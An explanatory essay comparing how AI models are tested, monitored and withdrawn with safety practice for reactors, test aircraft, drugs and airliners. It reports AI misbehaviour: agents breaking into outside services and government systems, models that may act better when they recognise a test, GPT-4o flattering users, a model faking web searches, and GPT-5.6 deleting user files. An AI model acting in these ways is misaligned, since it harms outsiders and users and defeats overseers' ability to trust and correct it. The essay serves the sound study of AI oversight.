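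The test started about nine hours late because the electricity grid needed the power, so a night shift with little preparation carried it out. While the operators were reducing the power, it fell almost to zero. They withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, but this raised it to only about 6% of full power. They went ahead with the test even though this type of reactor was unstable at low power.

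The rods also had a design flaw. They could raise the power instead of lowering it for the first few seconds after the operators inserted them. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following months. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year.

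The AI incidents resemble Chernobyl in how people managed the tests, although they did far less damage and the reactor was not pursuing a goal. The Chernobyl staff had treated their test as mainly electrical, so reactor safety specialists did not review it properly. Engineers had noticed the flaw in the rods at another plant in 1983, but nobody corrected it at Chernobyl or made sure the operators understood it. Similarly, OpenAI had a warning in May that did not reach the leaders who needed it in July.

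International investigators later concluded that the switched-off cooling system had not affected how the accident began or developed. It mattered more that the operators carried on under conditions the plan had not allowed for. The cooling system can therefore mislead as a parallel with AI tests run without safeguards, even though it is the most obvious one.

American nuclear rules address this problem. Before running a test that the plant's safety analysis doesn't describe, a plant's operator must assess whether the test needs the regulator's approval. A similar rule for AI could require a new review whenever testers use a more capable model, even if the test hasn't changed. Under such a rule, AISI would have had to reconsider internet access before it ran Mythos 5.

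### How test pilots protect people on the ground

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compares the AI incidents with a test aircraft falling on bystanders. A developer can reasonably take risks with its own systems, just as a test pilot can accept a personal risk. But the incidents were wrong because they affected Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer, who had not agreed to take part.

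US law requires flight tests to take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Companies also allow only essential crew on the riskier flights. Engineers on the ground monitor measurements from the aircraft in real time and can tell the pilot to stop the test.

Crews also extend an aircraft's limits in small steps. One danger at high speed is flutter, a vibration that takes energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing in seconds. Engineers first calculate the speed at which flutter should begin. The crew then flies well below that speed, shakes the wing slightly and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. If the result matches the calculation, they go a little faster. If the vibration lasts longer than expected, they stop until they know why.

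Tests of large rockets also have a safety officer who doesn't report to the launch team and who can destroy the rocket if it leaves its permitted path.

### A stepwise approach for AI

An AI equivalent would start from the conditions that make a hacking test dangerous, which include network access, the number of agents, the computing budget and missing safeguards. Testers would begin with a few agents, a small budget, a monitor on the boundary of the test environment and no outside connection. They would relax one condition at a time and read the transcripts before relaxing the next. Someone outside the testing team would decide in advance which behaviour should end the test, and would be able to stop it.

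OpenAI did almost the reverse in July. It launched tens of thousands of agents with large budgets and reduced safeguards, gave many of them impossible tasks and did not run its reasoning monitors. If 4% of agents under those conditions would misuse the shared service, a first batch of 100 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one that did. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs at AISI, so ten trial runs there would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that somebody reads the transcripts promptly.

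A test with a small batch of agents could still miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds work together. Testers therefore have to raise the number of agents gradually, along with the other limits, even if each agent has behaved well alone.

The larger difficulty is knowing when the next step is safe. Aircraft flutter usually gives some warning, and engineers can compare each measurement with a calculation. Nobody can calculate how often a model will try to leave its sandbox when its budget doubles, so testers can only extrapolate from what they have seen. A new model may behave differently, so testers have to start again from the first step. It may also recognise the early steps as tests and behave better in them than it will later.

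Distance protects people when an aircraft is tested over empty desert, because engineers can work out how far it could travel if something went wrong. They have no such calculation for an AI agent with even a narrow connection to the internet. The nearest equivalent to the desert is to disconnect the agent completely, which OpenAI has now chosen to do for training.

Developers can't keep their models offline forever, because customers want agents that use the internet. Airliners also have to fly over cities eventually, but a regulator certifies them first. OpenAI will decide for itself when its safeguards justify giving models in training live internet access again. Flight-test rules apply to every aircraft maker, while AI companies have mostly adopted their new precautions voluntarily. California's lawsuit could partly change that if the court finds a developer liable for what its models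 do to outsiders during a test.

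## What is found after release, and how drugs and aircraft are watched in use

After release, far more people use a product than tested it, for longer and under conditions its makers didn't choose. Their experience is a check on the earlier tests. In medicine, collecting it is called post-market surveillance. Aviation has a similar system, and its regulators have strong powers to order repairs.

### Why drug trials miss some harms

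Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared among 1,000 patients could still affect 3,000 people once a million have taken the drug. Larger trials would be more likely to detect rare harms, but they would also have to run longer to detect one that takes two years to develop. Trials also tend to leave out people who are pregnant, very old or taking several other drugs, though doctors later prescribe the drug to some of them.

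Downing and colleagues (2017) studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract reprinted in katheride, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or a safety notice from the FDA. Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

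Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The FDA usually judged that a drug was still worth having if doctors knew about the risk, so the events don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. But the study could include only harms that somebody had noticed.

Events were about twice as common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit. Drugs approved close to a regulatory deadline also had nearly twice as many, while those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many. A quick review may mean that the evidence was clear.

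*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action. That count includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. On the three measures both studies used, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) were affected.

### Reports, warnings and withdrawals

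American doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and a drug's maker must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. FDA staff look for illnesses that are reported with a drug more often than they would expect. Most side effects go unreported, though, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without a problem, so nobody can reliably calculate from them how common a side effect is.

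Such reports work best for rare and distinctive harms. If several healthy young people suffer liver failure after taking the same new drug, somebody will probably suspect the drug. An increase in a common illness is much harder to notice. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the people who took it for arthritis were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway. An early trial had raised concerns, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a longer trial against a placebo showed the extra risk clearly.

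Regulators can also add a warning, restrict who may prescribe a drug or require another study. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift at the FDA over the past decade towards evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market. With this approach, regulators risk accepting weaker evidence before approval because they expect better evidence later.

### Repair orders for a whole fleet

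An aircraft's maker must tell the FAA about failures and defects it learns of, design a correction and build it into future aircraft, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which may require inspections, repairs or limits on how airlines use the aircraft. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an operator that hasn't complied with a directive breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft.

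A single event can lead a regulator to issue an order. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers and issued an emergency directive on 28 November.

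The directive affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 fleet. Airlines could fix about two-thirds of them by going back to the previous software, according to ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*. ch-aviation reports that this took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines had until 30 November to comply.

The A320 flaw resembles an AI failure more than a worn part does, because every aircraft with the update had it. The case also shows why regulators need authority over products already in use. The update had passed aviation's checks, which are among the strictest for any software, but the flaw was discovered in flight.

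### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company had used. Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of customers tried the new version and seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the problem for some time.

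Some expert testers who talked to the model before release thought its behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the model.

The customer trial resembled a drug trial with a badly chosen endpoint. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so enrolling more customers would probably have made the wrong result look more certain. The same problem affected training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem when combined.

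Fortune (2025) reported that complaints spread on social media. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. In 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was consistent with that promise.

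### Two failures from 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.

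The bug had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Another of the three problems came from an instruction to write shorter answers, which had shown no ill effects in weeks of testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one test. Because the three problems affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Drug regulators had a similar difficulty with heart attacks among Vioxx users.

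The second failure was much easier to notice. In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 had erased their files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* explains that the model was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's entire home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox. One developer also said the model had wiped a live database, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

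Here the tests had given some warning. OpenAI's system card already said that the model might take destructive actions instead of asking the user, but a warning there evidently does little for users who don't read it. After the reports, OpenAI revised its instructions to steer people towards safer settings and added safeguards, which is roughly what happens when a regulator strengthens a drug's label.

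OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and mentioned a handful of cases. Outsiders can't check how rare they were because they don't know how many people used the model in this way. The closest public equivalent to a drug-reporting system is an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its entry on the deletions is titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The monitor draws on news reports, so it is likely to miss any failure that no journalist covers. California requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but the requirement doesn't cover ordinary data loss or flattery.

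### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares predictions made before a model's release with what happened afterwards. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before release, the researchers took conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

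They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods gave a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these (92%), and the usual test in seven (54%), hardly better than chance. Hard prompts can show how a model handles difficult cases, but they are evidently a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

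The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, it was more accurate in eight. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

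Most of that error came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. If OpenAI had been using the method before it released GPT-5.1, it would also have found calculator hacking, which that model was the first to do.

Using real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

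Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have since changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitation fooled an automated judge only 11.6% of the time when the model had no extra help. When it had a copy of the original code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing.

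The method can't anticipate new uses, and it is poor at finding very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, but if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week. Such cases still require tests designed around particular dangers.

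Only developers have recent private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study in full. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would do better. Their estimates of the rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. These estimates are accurate enough for a rough independent check, at least on OpenAI's chat models.

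### Withdrawing a model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can replace it for everyone at once. A downloadable model runs wherever someone has copied its weights.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and put them back online.

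| Product | Example | Speed of the remedy | What it couldn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Vioxx | Withdrawn after five years on sale | Harm to earlier patients |
| Aircraft | A320 software | Ordered 29 days after the event, with a two-day deadline | Aircraft that needed new hardware, until it was fitted |
| Hosted model | GPT-4o | Restored to the old version in about 24 hours | Advice the model had already given |
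| Downloadable model | WizardLM-2 | Removed from the developer's page in about a day | Copies already downloaded |

An airworthiness directive works because every airliner has a registered operator whom the regulator can find and punish, but nobody keeps a register of people who have copied a model. The developer can publish a corrected version, and companies that host the old one can drop it, but a criminal with a private copy has no reason to update. The developer also can't see how people use private copies, so it loses much of its ability to both detect and fix problems.

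Hosted models can be withdrawn very quickly. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5. The directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everybody.

Such speed harms people who depend on the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give users several months' notice before retiring a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Drug regulators face the same choice when a medicine helps many patients but harms a few, which is one reason they add warnings more often than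 they withdraw drugs.

A quick remedy also helps only once somebody has found the problem. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-4o within days, but it took months to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company found that it had rewarded goblin metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

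OpenAI removed the reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. This quirk was harmless, but a more dangerous one could pass to a successor in the same way, since developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Aviation's rule that makers must build a correction into future aircraft would be sensible to copy.

### Staged release

A developer can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by releasing a model to a few people first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. In 2026, Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release because they could find software flaws (Goldman, 2026). It gave them to selected organisations, then released Fable 5 to the public in June with new guardrails.

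Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and a new model fails badly in one conversation in a million. If the developer gives the new model 1% of the traffic, the model has about a 95% chance of failing at least once within three days. A full release would cause about 300 failures in that time. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

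In a staged release, as in the phases of a drug trial, more people are exposed as evidence accumulates. But a drug company must say in advance what it will measure, and it needs the regulator's consent before selling the drug. AI developers usually decide for themselves when to expand a release, and they may not have chosen any result that would stop them. The small trial of GPT-4o was a stage of this kind, and its results were misleading.

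Trusted security companies given early access to a model can show whether it is useful and reliable, but they are unlikely to behave like criminals, so their use is a weak test of how well its safeguards will stop misuse.

### Use inside the company

An unapproved drug in a warehouse harms nobody, and an uncertified airliner can't carry passengers. But a frontier model can have large effects before its release, because the developer's staff use it to write code and conduct research. Anthropic and selected organisations had Mythos-class models for months before the public did. OpenAI never meant to sell the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

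This internal period is useful for testing because employees give the model real work and the company can record all of it. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began using it in the company's coding tool. But staff are more expert than most customers, and they may not use the same product. Many Anthropic employees had been using a test version of Claude Code, and the company now wants more of them to use the public version.

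Outsiders may not hear about problems at this stage until much later. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government systems without authorisation in June 2026, and that the incidents became public only in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as outside, but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

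A lower standard for internal use is reasonable for faults such as an irritating tone, which employees can tolerate and report. It is harder to defend for an agent that can reach other people's computers, because those people are at risk whether or not the model is on sale. For such agents, a duty to report failures would have to begin when the company first uses the model.
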